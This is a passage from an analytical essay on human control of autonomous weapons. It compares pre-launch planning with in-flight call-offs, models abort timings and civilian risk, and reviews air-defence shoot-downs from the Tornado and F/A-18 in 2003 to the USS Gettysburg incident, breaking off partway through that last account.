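In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a blog post that does not represent the organisation's official position, Ekelhof shows how little of this may reach the person who releases the weapon. In Ekelhof's example, an F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. The pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, a collateral damage estimate, the recommended weapons, the aim point and a weather forecast. Once the pilot is within range, the computer suggests when to release the satellite-guided bomb, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot will probably never see the target, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyse the law.

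One could argue that pressing the switch is an informed decision because the pilot expects a particular effect on a known target, but one could also argue that it is not. Ekelhof prefers to ask how the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions. She calls this distributed control because many people exercise it at different times, some before anyone has chosen a weapon.

Other work supports the wider focus. CNA (2018), a study by an American research organisation, draws on recent military operations to conclude that focusing on the trigger pull alone would not adequately protect civilians. It recommends a safety net of good targeting practice, policy and testing. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that states could lawfully use weapons without direct human input in many situations if they followed similar steps and people still decided when and how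 to use the weapons. Even Roff, Moyes's co-author, writes for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law that Moyes's earliest version did not require physical control of the weapon. She takes human control to include the processes and doctrines that people create to manage war.

But planning is most thorough for fixed targets that staff know about in advance. When a target appears unexpectedly, Ekelhof writes, a pilot may receive only the information needed for the attack, and may not know what kind of target it is or why it matters. Troops defending themselves do not go through the elaborate planning process. A patrol that launches a loitering munition at a mortar has minutes to plan, so whoever is watching the screen has to make more of the judgments.

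### Wood's argument

Wood (2026) gives the fullest philosophical defence of control before launch. Groups such as Article 36 and Human Rights Watch demand that people control every individual attack, and Wood starts by addressing this demand, which he regards as a disguised ban on autonomous weapons. The demand would also rule out missile-defence systems that militaries have used for decades, and perhaps weapons that release several warheads over an area, because nobody can foresee exactly what each warhead will hit.

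Like Roff and Moyes, Wood holds that taking part in an attack doesn't guarantee meaningful control. To show that taking part isn't necessary either, he describes an office thermostat. He sets it to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and it runs the heating without further input from him. Suppose a visiting colleague has a medical condition that makes the room too cold for them. The thermostat can't respond to that moral reason, but Wood says he still controls it, even if he can change the setting only in the early morning. He has failed to consider his colleague. Wood uses the example against the tracking condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. In his view, weapons carry out processes and don't make decisions, so the people using them are the ones who must respond to reasons.

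Wood then lists ways to narrow what a weapon can do. A drone with one grenade can't bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. Users can set a drone to deactivate after an hour. If its sensors confuse tanks with farm machinery, users can keep it away from farmland or send it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. They can also require several sensors to agree, set a minimum confidence or load a list of markings that identify what it must not attack.

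Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules for a weapon, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. He concludes that people have meaningful control if they are in the policy loop and understand the weapon well enough to foresee and limit its effects. He assumes that these people act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

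Wood calls a weapon used in this way a will-extending system. A soldier who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in a grid square, and sends a suitable weapon to do it, has extended their will through the machine. If it hits a bulldozer by mistake, the soldier is still the author of the attack. With a will-offloading system, by contrast, people let the system form the judgment for them. Wood's main example is software that recommends targets to analysts. If the analysts defer to it, they are not in meaningful control, even though a person approves every strike. Some decision-support software does help people judge better, and Wood accepts that the software's design and its users' training affect whether they judge better or defer to it.

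By the same reasoning, an operator who can call off a strike but defers to the software is not in control, whereas a planner who sends a well-understood weapon to a well-chosen place is. But planners can defer to software too. If staff load a munition with target descriptions that a program recommended and nobody examined, they have left the judgment to software before launch. Wood replies that people who deploy an autonomous weapon must consider the whole engagement in advance, whereas users of decision-support software start from its advice. Wood's reply describes conscientious planners, but a conscientious operator can be just as careful in deciding whether to call off a strike.

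Wood's argument succeeds against the claim that every strike needs a live operator. It shows less about the value of being able to call off a strike, because his standard for control is easy to meet. He says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control of it and is using it criminally. By that standard, a commander could have meaningful control of a munition that kills a passing family. The argument establishes who is responsible for those deaths, but an operator with a working link to the munition might have prevented them.

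### Directives, commands and employment rules

Exercising control in advance requires a written record of what people have decided. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients record the treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. It is meant for machines that act too fast for people to follow, or so slowly that people stop paying attention.

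A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. They would rehearse missions in simulation, slowing fast missions and speeding up slow ones so that people could judge each step. The directive would describe the machine and the conditions it needs, the missions it may perform, the legal limits, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and the records the machine must keep. Devitt compares the commander's signature to informed consent. A commander who had only part of the relevant information could not take moral responsibility for the result.

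Devitt also reports the model's main weakness: extensive evidence shows that medical directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations cover every possibility. She suggests that machines may be easier to plan for, since people can restrict their functions and a machine can't change its mind about the agreement. But following instructions exactly doesn't help if they no longer fit the facts. A munition without a data link also has nobody to interpret its instructions in flight, as a relative or doctor at the bedside can interpret a medical directive.

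In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use the same phrase for a different idea. They begin with mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, but let them work out how. A machine would receive the commander's intent and some limits, and could use initiative within them.

Hepworth and colleagues give the example of an unarmed vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to favour concealment over speed and to report with a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message fails and it takes the detour anyway. The commander's approval arrives partway through. They present this as good initiative, and for an ambulance it probably is. For a munition, planned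 limits can replace a call-off only if they still hold when the link fails, because a munition that exceeded them might kill people the commander had meant to protect.

Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a January study for the US Army War College, takes a stricter line on this point. He reads the Pentagon's rule on ending an engagement or seeking further input as requiring a weapon that can't get new guidance to destroy itself or return to base. His complaint is that the directive says much about developing autonomous weapons and little about using them. He proposes four principles:

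- **Certification.** The people who plan for or operate the weapons would need a formal qualification, with coursework and evaluated simulated missions.
- **Authority.** Planning by a trained and certified staff would count as the human judgment needed to launch. A division or joint task force might authorise weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, and a brigade or battalion the less controversial ones.
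- **Restrictions.** A checklist would make staff specify flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets and how long the weapon may operate without human contact.
- **Accountability.** Units would report and investigate unintended attacks, perhaps through a database like the one the Pentagon uses for aviation safety.

These rules are practical, and an inspector could check whether a unit had followed them. Deveraux's definition of control is less useful than this checklist. He writes that "a human is always in the loop", because people design every weapon and decide when to use it, and he wants the Pentagon to define the loop so broadly that no weapon could fall outside human control. Every weapon would meet that standard, so it does not help anyone tell a careful attack from a careless one.

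### Shells, cruise missiles and the passage of time

Defenders of this view rely heavily on comparisons with older weapons. Wood argues that if control had to continue during the attack, long-range artillery, fire-and-forget missiles and anti-tank mines would all be inherently wrong, a conclusion he thinks is plainly false. Deveraux quotes a 2018 US working paper that compares an autonomous weapon restricted to an enemy headquarters complex with artillery fired at the same ground.

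The comparison does show that a weapon can be under control even if it can't be recalled. An artillery crew whose observer can see the target knows roughly what the shell will hit, because it usually lands within a minute or two. But a cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes about 67 minutes to travel 1,000 kilometres, and some loitering munitions wait for hours. The longer the weapon is in the air, the more likely someone is to have walked into the target area. Ekelhof notes that targets and their surroundings change continually, so staff keep updating their information. Without a link, they can't pass an update to a weapon in flight.

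Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, makes a similar point about an archer. A skilled archer allows for the wind and waits for a lull, but control over the arrow still depends on how long it flies and what might happen on the way. Devitt then imagines a child walking into a targeted building after launch. For most of history, she writes, people have regarded such a death as terrible but not immoral, because those who fired acted to the best of their ability and knowledge. That excuse is convincing for an archer, who cannot call back an arrow, but weaker for a commander who could have used a missile with a data link, or who had one and assigned nobody to watch.

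Wood accepts part of this. He writes that precautions will probably need to be more extensive as the time and distance between release and impact grow, and that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in flight. He proposes tighter limits on where and for how long the weapon operates. American officials have worried about the same two factors. Deveraux cites Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, on a small munition that the US Air Force designed to search for vehicles. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders feared that it would attack the wrong things, especially as the search area or mission length increased.

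Tighter limits work well where few civilians can enter the area and the targets are hard to confuse with anything else. One example is the US Navy's CAPTOR, a Cold War mine that lay on the seabed and launched a torpedo at submarines but did not react to surface ships. Tighter limits also suit a munition that searches empty desert for tanks for ten minutes, or a strike on a fenced military site that someone has watched until just before launch, if the weapon arrives soon afterwards. In these settings, there would seldom be a mistake for a call-off to correct.

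A time limit helps less when the weapon has far to travel. Planners can shorten a munition's search from two hours to ten minutes, but they can't make a cruise missile cover 1,000 kilometres in less than an hour. They can choose a target whose surroundings seldom change, or an hour when the building is usually empty, but both choices depend on forecasts. Wood suggests attacking at night, when farmers are unlikely to be in the fields, but this would be a poor choice during a harvest, when many work after dark. An operator watching through a camera might notice a combine harvester, whereas a limit based on the wrong forecast would let the attack continue.

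Limiting the weapon to a small area doesn't solve the problem in towns or on busy roads either. Even with a limit of 50 metres and two minutes, a child on a bicycle could ride into the area. Planners could make the limits so tight that almost nothing unexpected could happen, but that would remove much of the reason for using a weapon that searches. As Deveraux explains, the point of such weapons is to send them into a large area with limited information about the target.

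One of Deveraux's own proposals would let operators intervene after launch. He imagines loitering munitions forming an "aerial minefield" that attacks armoured or tracked vehicles inside a set boundary. He writes that one advantage over buried mines is that operators could switch it off to let friendly and neutral traffic pass. He would still allow it to operate when communications were too poor for anyone to supervise it. Planners who use such a weapon near a road therefore have to decide before launch what it should do if the link fails or the operator doesn't answer, just as someone in Trabucco's scenario had already decided that the drone should strike.

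## Flight times of ground strikes compared with anti-air missile engagements

An operator may fail to answer because the weapon arrives too soon. Many ground strikes are over as quickly as air defence engagements, the usual example of fighting that is too fast for people to supervise. Whether an operator can call off a strike depends less on how long the weapon flies than on when the reason to stop it appears, and it also depends on what the operator loses by stopping it.

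### The time a call-off needs

The small munition in the earlier example takes 0.5 seconds to receive a command and 1.7 seconds to turn away. If the operator needs 3.8 seconds before sending the command, the whole call-off takes 6 seconds:

| Step | Illustrative time |
|---|---|
| The operator notices a change | 1.0 s |
| The operator understands what it is | 1.5 s |
| The operator decides to stop the strike | 1.3 s |
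| The command reaches the weapon | 0.5 s |
| The weapon turns far enough away | 1.7 s |
| Total | 6.0 s |

The times for noticing, understanding and deciding are assumptions about someone already watching the right part of the screen. As a rough comparison, US Army gunnery tests score helicopter crews on how quickly they hit a target with a Hellfire, a laser-guided missile. Under the Army's *Engagement Time Point Calculation Sheets*, a crew earns full marks for hitting a target 5 kilometres away within 28 seconds. The missile's flight takes about 18 of those seconds in mild weather, according to the Army's *Munitions for Helicopter Weapon Systems*, leaving about 10 for everything else. At other distances, the time left after the flight is 9 to 11 seconds. A crew that takes a total of 40 seconds at 5 kilometres still earns 70 points out of 100. Starting an attack involves more work than stopping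 one, so 6 seconds is plausible for an attentive operator, but a distracted one could easily need 10 or more.

The operator has only the time between a change becoming visible and the last call-off point, which is 2.2 seconds before impact for this munition. If a boy on a bicycle comes into view 20 seconds before impact, the operator has 17.8 seconds to notice him, understand and decide, which is plenty. Had the boy appeared 5 seconds before impact, the operator would have 2.8 seconds, a second less than needed at the assumed pace. These margins are the same whether the weapon has been in the air for 25 seconds or an hour.

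A long flight can therefore leave the operator very little time to call off a strike. Suppose a cruise missile flies at 246 metres per second and the operator can see the target only through the missile's camera. The camera first shows the street clearly from 2 kilometres away, 8.1 seconds before impact. A 450-kilogram warhead might have to miss by 200 metres, which takes about 4.5 seconds if the missile can accelerate sideways as hard as the small munition. The command takes another half second. That leaves 3.1 seconds for the operator's part of the call-off, which requires 3.8. If a drone had been watching the street throughout, the operator could have used most of the flight to decide whether to call off the strike.

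### Flight times from published figures

Flight time is distance divided by average speed. An air-to-ground missile that averages 320 metres per second takes 25 seconds to cover 8 kilometres, and a loitering munition that dives along a 500-metre path at 50 metres per second takes 10 seconds. An interceptor that averages 900 metres per second takes about 22 seconds to cover 20 kilometres.

Manufacturers and armed forces publish enough figures to repeat the calculation for some real weapons. The U.S. Navy's *Tomahawk Cruise Missile* (2021) gives a range of 1,600 kilometres but describes the speed only as high subsonic. SlashGear's *Everything To Know About Tomahawk Missiles* puts it at around 550 miles per hour, or 246 metres per second. AeroVironment's *Switchblade 300 Block 20* (2025) lists a top speed of 161 kilometres per hour for the current Switchblade 300, and the company's *Switchblade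 300 Block20 Datasheet* gives a maximum height of 152 metres above the ground. The larger Switchblade 600 reaches 185 kilometres per hour and operates at about 200 metres, according to Army Technology's *Switchblade Tactical Missile System*. For a ship's 20 mm close-in gun, the table substitutes the Army's figures for shells of the same calibre fired from a helicopter cannon.

| Weapon | Distance | Average speed | Flight time | Basis |
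|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk at full range | 1,600 km | 246 m/s | 108 minutes | Published range and speed |
| Air-to-ground missile | 8 km | 320 m/s | 25 s | Round numbers |
| Hellfire | 8 km | 216 m/s | 37 s | Published flight time |
| Hellfire | 2 km | 333 m/s | 6 s | Published flight time |
| Loitering munition, shallow dive | 500 m | 50 m/s | 10 s | Round numbers |
| Switchblade 600, vertical dive | 200 m | 51 m/s | 3.9 s | Published height and speed |
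| Switchblade 300, vertical dive | 152 m | 45 m/s | 3.4 s | Published height and speed |
| Medium-range interceptor | 20 km | 900 m/s | 22 s | Round numbers |
| 20 mm shell | 2 km | 400 m/s | 5 s | Published flight time |
| 20 mm shell | 1 km | 667 m/s | 1.5 s | Published flight time |

Dividing distance by top speed underestimates the flight time of anything that slows down on the way. The Hellfire's maximum speed is 950 miles per hour, or 425 metres per second. At that speed it would cover 8 kilometres in 19 seconds, but the Army gives 37 seconds at 21°C and 45 seconds at −32°C. Shells leave the 20 mm cannon at about 1,030 metres per second, which would take them 2 kilometres in about 2 seconds, but they actually take 5. The interceptor's average of 900 metres per second is only an example, and a real interceptor would also need time to accelerate.

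The crew has several opportunities to call off a Hellfire strike during the missile's 37-second flight to a target 8 kilometres away. Under the Army's timings, the crew can wait up to 15 seconds after launch before switching on the laser. They can then hold the spot away from the target for 12 seconds, spend 2 seconds moving it across, and keep it on the target for the last 8. Because the missile will hit the target only if the crew starts moving the spot about 10 seconds before impact, this is closer to a late approval than to a veto. A crew with doubts can leave the spot where it is, provided that it is on harmless ground. *TM 1-1520-238-10*, an operating manual for the Apache helicopter, says that the cockpit displays the flight time of each missile the pilot has launched, so the crew need not guess how long is left.

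Whether an operator has time to abort a strike depends largely on the angle of the dive. A vertical dive by the Switchblade 300 lasts 3.4 seconds. If the last call-off point is 2.2 seconds before impact, the operator has 1.2 seconds to react. A dive of 10 seconds or more from the same height requires a shallow angle, about 18 degrees below the horizontal for a 500-metre path.

The munition's promoters are vague about how late an operator can call off a strike. In ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020), the company promised that operators could cancel an attack "within seconds of impact". A reference article, *AeroVironment Switchblade*, puts the limit at a few seconds before impact. Seapower reported that operators could abort a Switchblade 600 strike "at any time", which can't be literally true of the last second or two.

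### If civilians arrive at random

A simple model shows how much risk a call-off can remove. Suppose that nobody is near the target at launch and that civilians then arrive independently and at random, once every ten minutes on average, and stay until impact. The operator sees each arrival at once and always calls off the strike, the link always works, and the call-off takes 6 seconds. None of these numbers comes from a real battlefield.

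If arrivals are random and average one every ten minutes, the chance of at least one during *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−*t*/600). When the operator can call off the strike, only an arrival in the last 6 seconds is too late to act on, and the chance of one is about 1 per cent, however long the flight. Without a call-off, an arrival at any point in the flight is too late, and the chance of one is about 4 per cent for a 25-second flight and 86 per cent for a 20-minute flight.

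Busier and quieter places give very different results:

| Average time between arrivals | Last 6 seconds, with a call-off | 25-second flight, no call-off | 20-minute flight, no call-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 9.5% | 34% | Almost 100% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 4.1% | 86% |
| 1 day | 0.007% | 0.03% | 1.4% |

At a remote site that someone visits once a day, planning before launch accounts for nearly all the reduction in risk, and calling off the strike adds little, even when the flight lasts 20 minutes. On a busy street, an operator who reacts perfectly would still be too late about one time in ten.

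Calling off strikes also means that fewer reach their targets. In the model, with a 20-minute flight and arrivals every ten minutes, the operator would have to stop about 86 per cent of the strikes. A commander who wanted to hit the target would do better to choose a quieter hour or a weapon that can wait nearby.

A short flight with no usable call-off can be safer than a long one with a good call-off. The chance that someone arrives during a 3.4-second dive is about 0.6 per cent, less than the 1 per cent risk that remains on a longer flight that an operator can stop. This holds only if the operator has an up-to-date view of the scene when the dive begins. If the operator last checked the surroundings 10 seconds earlier, someone could also have arrived in that time, and the risk rises to about 2.2 per cent.

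Some of the assumptions exaggerate the value of a call-off. One is that people who walk into a target area stay there, when they often walk out again. If everyone left after two minutes, only arrivals in the last two minutes would matter, and the risk for a 20-minute flight with no call-off would fall from 86 per cent to 18 per cent. The risk for the 25-second flight would stay at 4 per cent, because nobody would have time to leave.

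Real operators also miss people arriving at the target. If the operator overlooked half of the arrivals and never noticed them later, about 2.5 per cent of the 25-second flights and 23 per cent of the 20-minute flights would end with a civilian at the target, despite the option to call off the strike. The 23 per cent may be too high, because an operator with 20 minutes would probably notice some people at a second look, but the operator's ability to perceive arrivals clearly matters as much as the time available.

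The chain of command may add more delay than the operator does. A drone crew that sees a bus pull up beside a cruise missile's target may have to call a headquarters, which then has to contact whoever can redirect the missile. If this takes a minute, the chance that an arrival like this comes too late to act on rises from 1 per cent to almost 10 per cent. RTX's *Modern, mature, powerful* advertises that a Tomahawk can change course "instantly on command", but even if it can, the calls beforehand would take just as long.

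### What each crew loses by holding fire

The table shows similar flight times for the interceptor (22 seconds) and the ground missile (25 seconds), but the crews work under different pressures because the air-defence crew's deadline depends on the incoming weapon. Suppose that a radar detects a missile 30 kilometres from a base, flying towards it at 300 metres per second, and that the crew has to destroy it at least 3 kilometres out. The missile reaches that point after 90 seconds, and an interceptor that averages 900 metres per second needs about 3 seconds to get there, so the crew has about 87 seconds to identify the missile and fire. If the missile flies at 900 metres per second, the crew has about 27 seconds, and in either case a crew that uses all the available time can't fire a second shot.

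If ten such missiles arrive together, a crew with 27 seconds to respond has an average of 2.7 seconds for each. Work (2021) explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that the American Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have automatic modes for raids that would overwhelm human operators. Crews can quickly take back control, which he considers especially important when friendly aircraft are in the area.

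An air-defence crew can sometimes call off an interceptor after launch. If the object on the radar then turns out to be a missile, the crew needs another interceptor and enough time to use it. Otherwise the crew and the people it is defending may die.

The operator of a ground strike usually chooses when to begin. Calling off the strike normally loses a munition and an opportunity to attack. The loss is smaller with a loitering munition that can attack again, or with the U.S. Navy's current Tomahawks, which can circle over an area or switch in flight to any of 15 stored alternative targets.

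A rough calculation shows how far this difference should affect the decision. Let *p* be the operator's estimate of the chance that a strike would be a mistake, *H* the harm if it is, and *C* the harm of holding fire when the strike would have been right. The expected harm is *pH* from going ahead and (1 − *p*)*C* from holding fire, so holding fire is better when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*).

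For an air-defence crew, a mistake in either direction might kill a similar number of people. If *C* equals *H*, the crew should hold fire only if it thinks the target is more likely than not to be harmless. If a ground operator would lose only a munition and an opportunity, and values them at a hundredth of the harm from a wrongful strike, the operator should call off the strike when the probability that it is wrongful exceeds 1/101, or about 1 per cent. The exact ratio is a moral judgement, but with any ratio of that order, a small doubt is enough reason to stop.

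This also saves time, because the ground operator need not work out who the boy on the bicycle is, or whether he will stop before he reaches the truck. The air-defence crew, by contrast, has to work out whether the object on the screen is an airliner or a missile, because either mistake could be disastrous. With standing orders to call off a strike whenever someone unexpected appears, the ground operator might cut the time spent understanding and deciding from 2.8 seconds to 1, and the whole call-off from 6 seconds to 4.2. However, more strikes would be called off unnecessarily.

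Ground strikes do not always allow this. A patrol under mortar fire may lose soldiers if its operator calls off a strike on the mortar. An operator striking a missile launcher that is preparing to fire at a city has a deadline much like an air-defence crew's. In such cases *C* is large, and people may die if the operator calls off the strike at the first doubt.

### Whether the allowance for air defence extends to ground strikes

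Amoroso and Tamburrini argue in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* that the law should accept weaker human control over some defensive systems. They say human control should stop a malfunction from harming civilians, keep someone accountable when a weapon breaks the law, and ensure that a person makes the decisions that affect people's lives.

They think that, for most weapons, these jobs require a person to select the target, or at least to choose among targets that software suggests. States could agree on exceptions. One exception would allow level 4 of Sharkey's scale, a supervisor with the power to override, for exclusively defensive systems such as the Phalanx gun, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS when they protect inhabited places or vehicles from incoming shells and rockets.

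Like Wood, they object that one strict rule for every weapon would ban long-accepted defences, and they think supervision may be enough to serve the purposes of human control in these systems. They acknowledge that an attack may require a response faster than a person can react, and for such cases they suggest special rules and clearer displays. A display might colour each incoming object by how closely it resembles a known projectile, so that the operator at least knows where to look. But they do not explain how a supervisor who can't react in time would prevent a mistake. In the fastest engagements, most of the protection has to come from limits on where the system may fire and at what.

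Those limits are easier to set for rockets and shells than for most targets on the ground. A mortar bomb has nobody aboard, and few harmless objects approach a base along a similar path at a similar speed. A truck on a farm road may carry a mortar, civilians or both. The case for the exception is therefore strongest for a system that fires only at projectiles. It is weaker for one that may also fire at aircraft with people aboard, and air-defence crews have shot down friendly and civilian aircraft by mistake.

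The exception does not easily extend to a munition that searches for vehicles, even if soldiers launch it to defend themselves, because it strikes wherever the enemy is, perhaps beside someone's house. Amoroso and Tamburrini also count the ability to loiter as a reason for more human control, because it makes a weapon's behaviour less predictable. Loitering also weakens the argument that there was no time to ask, since a munition that can circle for 20 minutes can usually wait for an answer.

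Britain's experience with the Brimstone, an air-launched missile, supports this caution. Amoroso and Tamburrini write that its first version worked only in an autonomous mode, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that would let people select the targets with a laser, so it evidently did not think speed was enough to justify autonomous targeting.

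A semi-autonomous weapon doesn't need the exception, because a person has already selected its target. Amoroso and Tamburrini place most fire-and-forget missiles at level 1, their highest level of human control, whether or not anyone can stop them in flight. That is reasonable for a missile that arrives in 6 seconds but harder to accept for one that flies for 108 minutes. For targets that planners have chosen in advance, Amoroso and Tamburrini would let an operator simply confirm that nothing affecting the attack's lawfulness has changed. If the operator confirms this at launch and the Tomahawk then flies its full range, the check is almost two hours old at impact. The same reasoning supports a later check and a way to act on it, although their scale requires neither.

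Robert Work opposes any general rule that people must be able to stop a weapon at every step. His example is an American bomb dispenser that releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles. Each munition finds and attacks a vehicle within seconds, so he calculates that supervising them all would take 40 operators. He adds that militaries have never had to meet such a standard for unguided weapons, and that applying it only to guided ones might lead commanders to use less precise bombs and kill more civilians.

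The calculation assumes that someone must be able to stop each small munition separately. With a data link to the dispenser, one operator could cancel the release of all 40 until just before they were released. The last chance to call off the strike would then come a few seconds before the first impact, much as it does with a diving Switchblade. The remaining risk would depend on who could enter the target area in those seconds. The dispenser can cover about 460 by 150 metres, far more than the surroundings of a single truck.

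Even this more modest call-off requires a data link, which has drawbacks. Work says that a link could have solved the problem with the small searching munition that the Pentagon declined to field, but would have added cost and new vulnerabilities. That is a serious objection to putting a link on every weapon, but a weaker one for long-range missiles such as the Tomahawk, which already have links.

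## What air-defence crews did with the time they had

Air-defence crews have worked for decades with the abort commands and automatic modes that now appear on ground-attack weapons. Some of their mistakes killed people, and official inquiries have reconstructed what the crews saw, how long they had and what they did. The crews usually had more than the six seconds that an attentive operator might need to call off a strike, but they seldom tried to stop the engagement because they rarely doubted that they had identified the target correctly.

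### A minute to decide about a Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings. The battery's radar screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar signals, coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

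Several faults had combined to produce that picture. Patriot's software recognised missiles partly by how they flew, and its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado matched them as it began its descent. Its IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could find out what else was in the sky only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

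The crew had a minute but almost no independent information to check the symbol against. The Board concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice at spotting false alarms. Waiting would also have seemed dangerous, since a real anti-radiation missile could have killed the crew.

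The crew could in principle have aborted the interceptor after launch, but they would have had no reason to if they still believed the symbol. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), a Patriot system in semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight. The Board criticised the doctrine of firing early but did not discuss an abort.

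### The order that fired on an F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, the batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready, so crews in effect had to approve a launch rather than veto it.

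On 2 April, radar interference created a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the place where the ballistic missile should have been, it switched on its seeker, which found a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, whom The Register (2004) names as Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to his aircraft carrier and died instantly.

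An Army board later found that there had been enough evidence at the time to end the engagement after launch, and recommended reprimanding the tactical director. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. He considers the reprimand unwarranted because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and he doubts they ever knew they had engaged an F/A-18.

Both views could be partly right. The director needed to know only that the reported ballistic missile was probably false to call off the interceptor, not that an F/A-18 was nearby. But the director would have had to realise this in the short time after an unintended launch, and doubt a system that the Army had taught its crews to trust.

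Hawley traces the problem to how the automatic mode originated. Its designers adapted it from Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few other objects would be in the way and commanders would accept great risks. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Its automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement. The general who asked for Hawley's help in 2004 described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had warned about automatic operation in an unpublished 1992 paper. He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, regardless of what controls the crew has.

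The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, also recommended more operator involvement and control. It found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, which Iraq did not launch. The US Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, had already gone further. After the second shoot-down, it forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to ask permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. It did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

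### Two airliners

On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The US Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of the aircraft as a possible threat. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them. One of them had also linked it to a military IFF code that it was not transmitting.

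The captain of the Vincennes used some of the time well. His ship broadcast warnings, and he let the aircraft come closer than he had first intended before he fired. Someone in the control room suggested that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain of a nearby US frigate, watching the same aircraft, judged that it was not a threat. But the Vincennes crew expected an attack, and the inquiry concluded that under stress they had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that expectation. The missiles took about 20 seconds to reach the airliner. The crew could have called off the strike in that time, but the evidence that should have prompted them to do so had been available before launch. *Machine Failing* (2024), a journal article on military accidents, puts more weight on flaws in how militaries buy and develop software, and uses both the Vincennes and the Patriot shoot-downs as cases.

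On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran had just fired missiles at American forces in Iraq and expected retaliation. According to Iran's civil aviation authority, the unit had moved its launcher and failed to realign it, so its bearings were off by 107 degrees. The airliner, which was climbing away from the airport, therefore appeared to be approaching from another direction. The operator reported the target, but the message did not reach the command centre, and he fired without the required permission. A senior Revolutionary Guards commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide. Canada and Ukraine, which both lost citizens, rejected Iran's account as inadequate.

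Ten seconds is very little time to discover an alignment error. But the unit fired a second missile about half a minute after the first, so the operator had another chance to stop. The rule requiring permission would have prevented both launches if the operator had followed it, because it meant holding fire when headquarters did not respond.

### The Gettysburg's second missile

The best recent evidence on whether a crew can stop a missile in flight comes from the cruiser USS Gettysburg. In December 2024, while protecting an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea from attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement, it fired at two US Navy F/A-18s that were coming in to land. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, puts both launches between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time. The first missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected, and the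 second missed.

The jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the cruiser had taken no part in planning that night's air strikes, the watch was changing, a helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage, and its IFF was malfunctioning. The sailors on watch did not know about the IFF failure, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Observers on the ship also believed every friendly aircraft had already landed.

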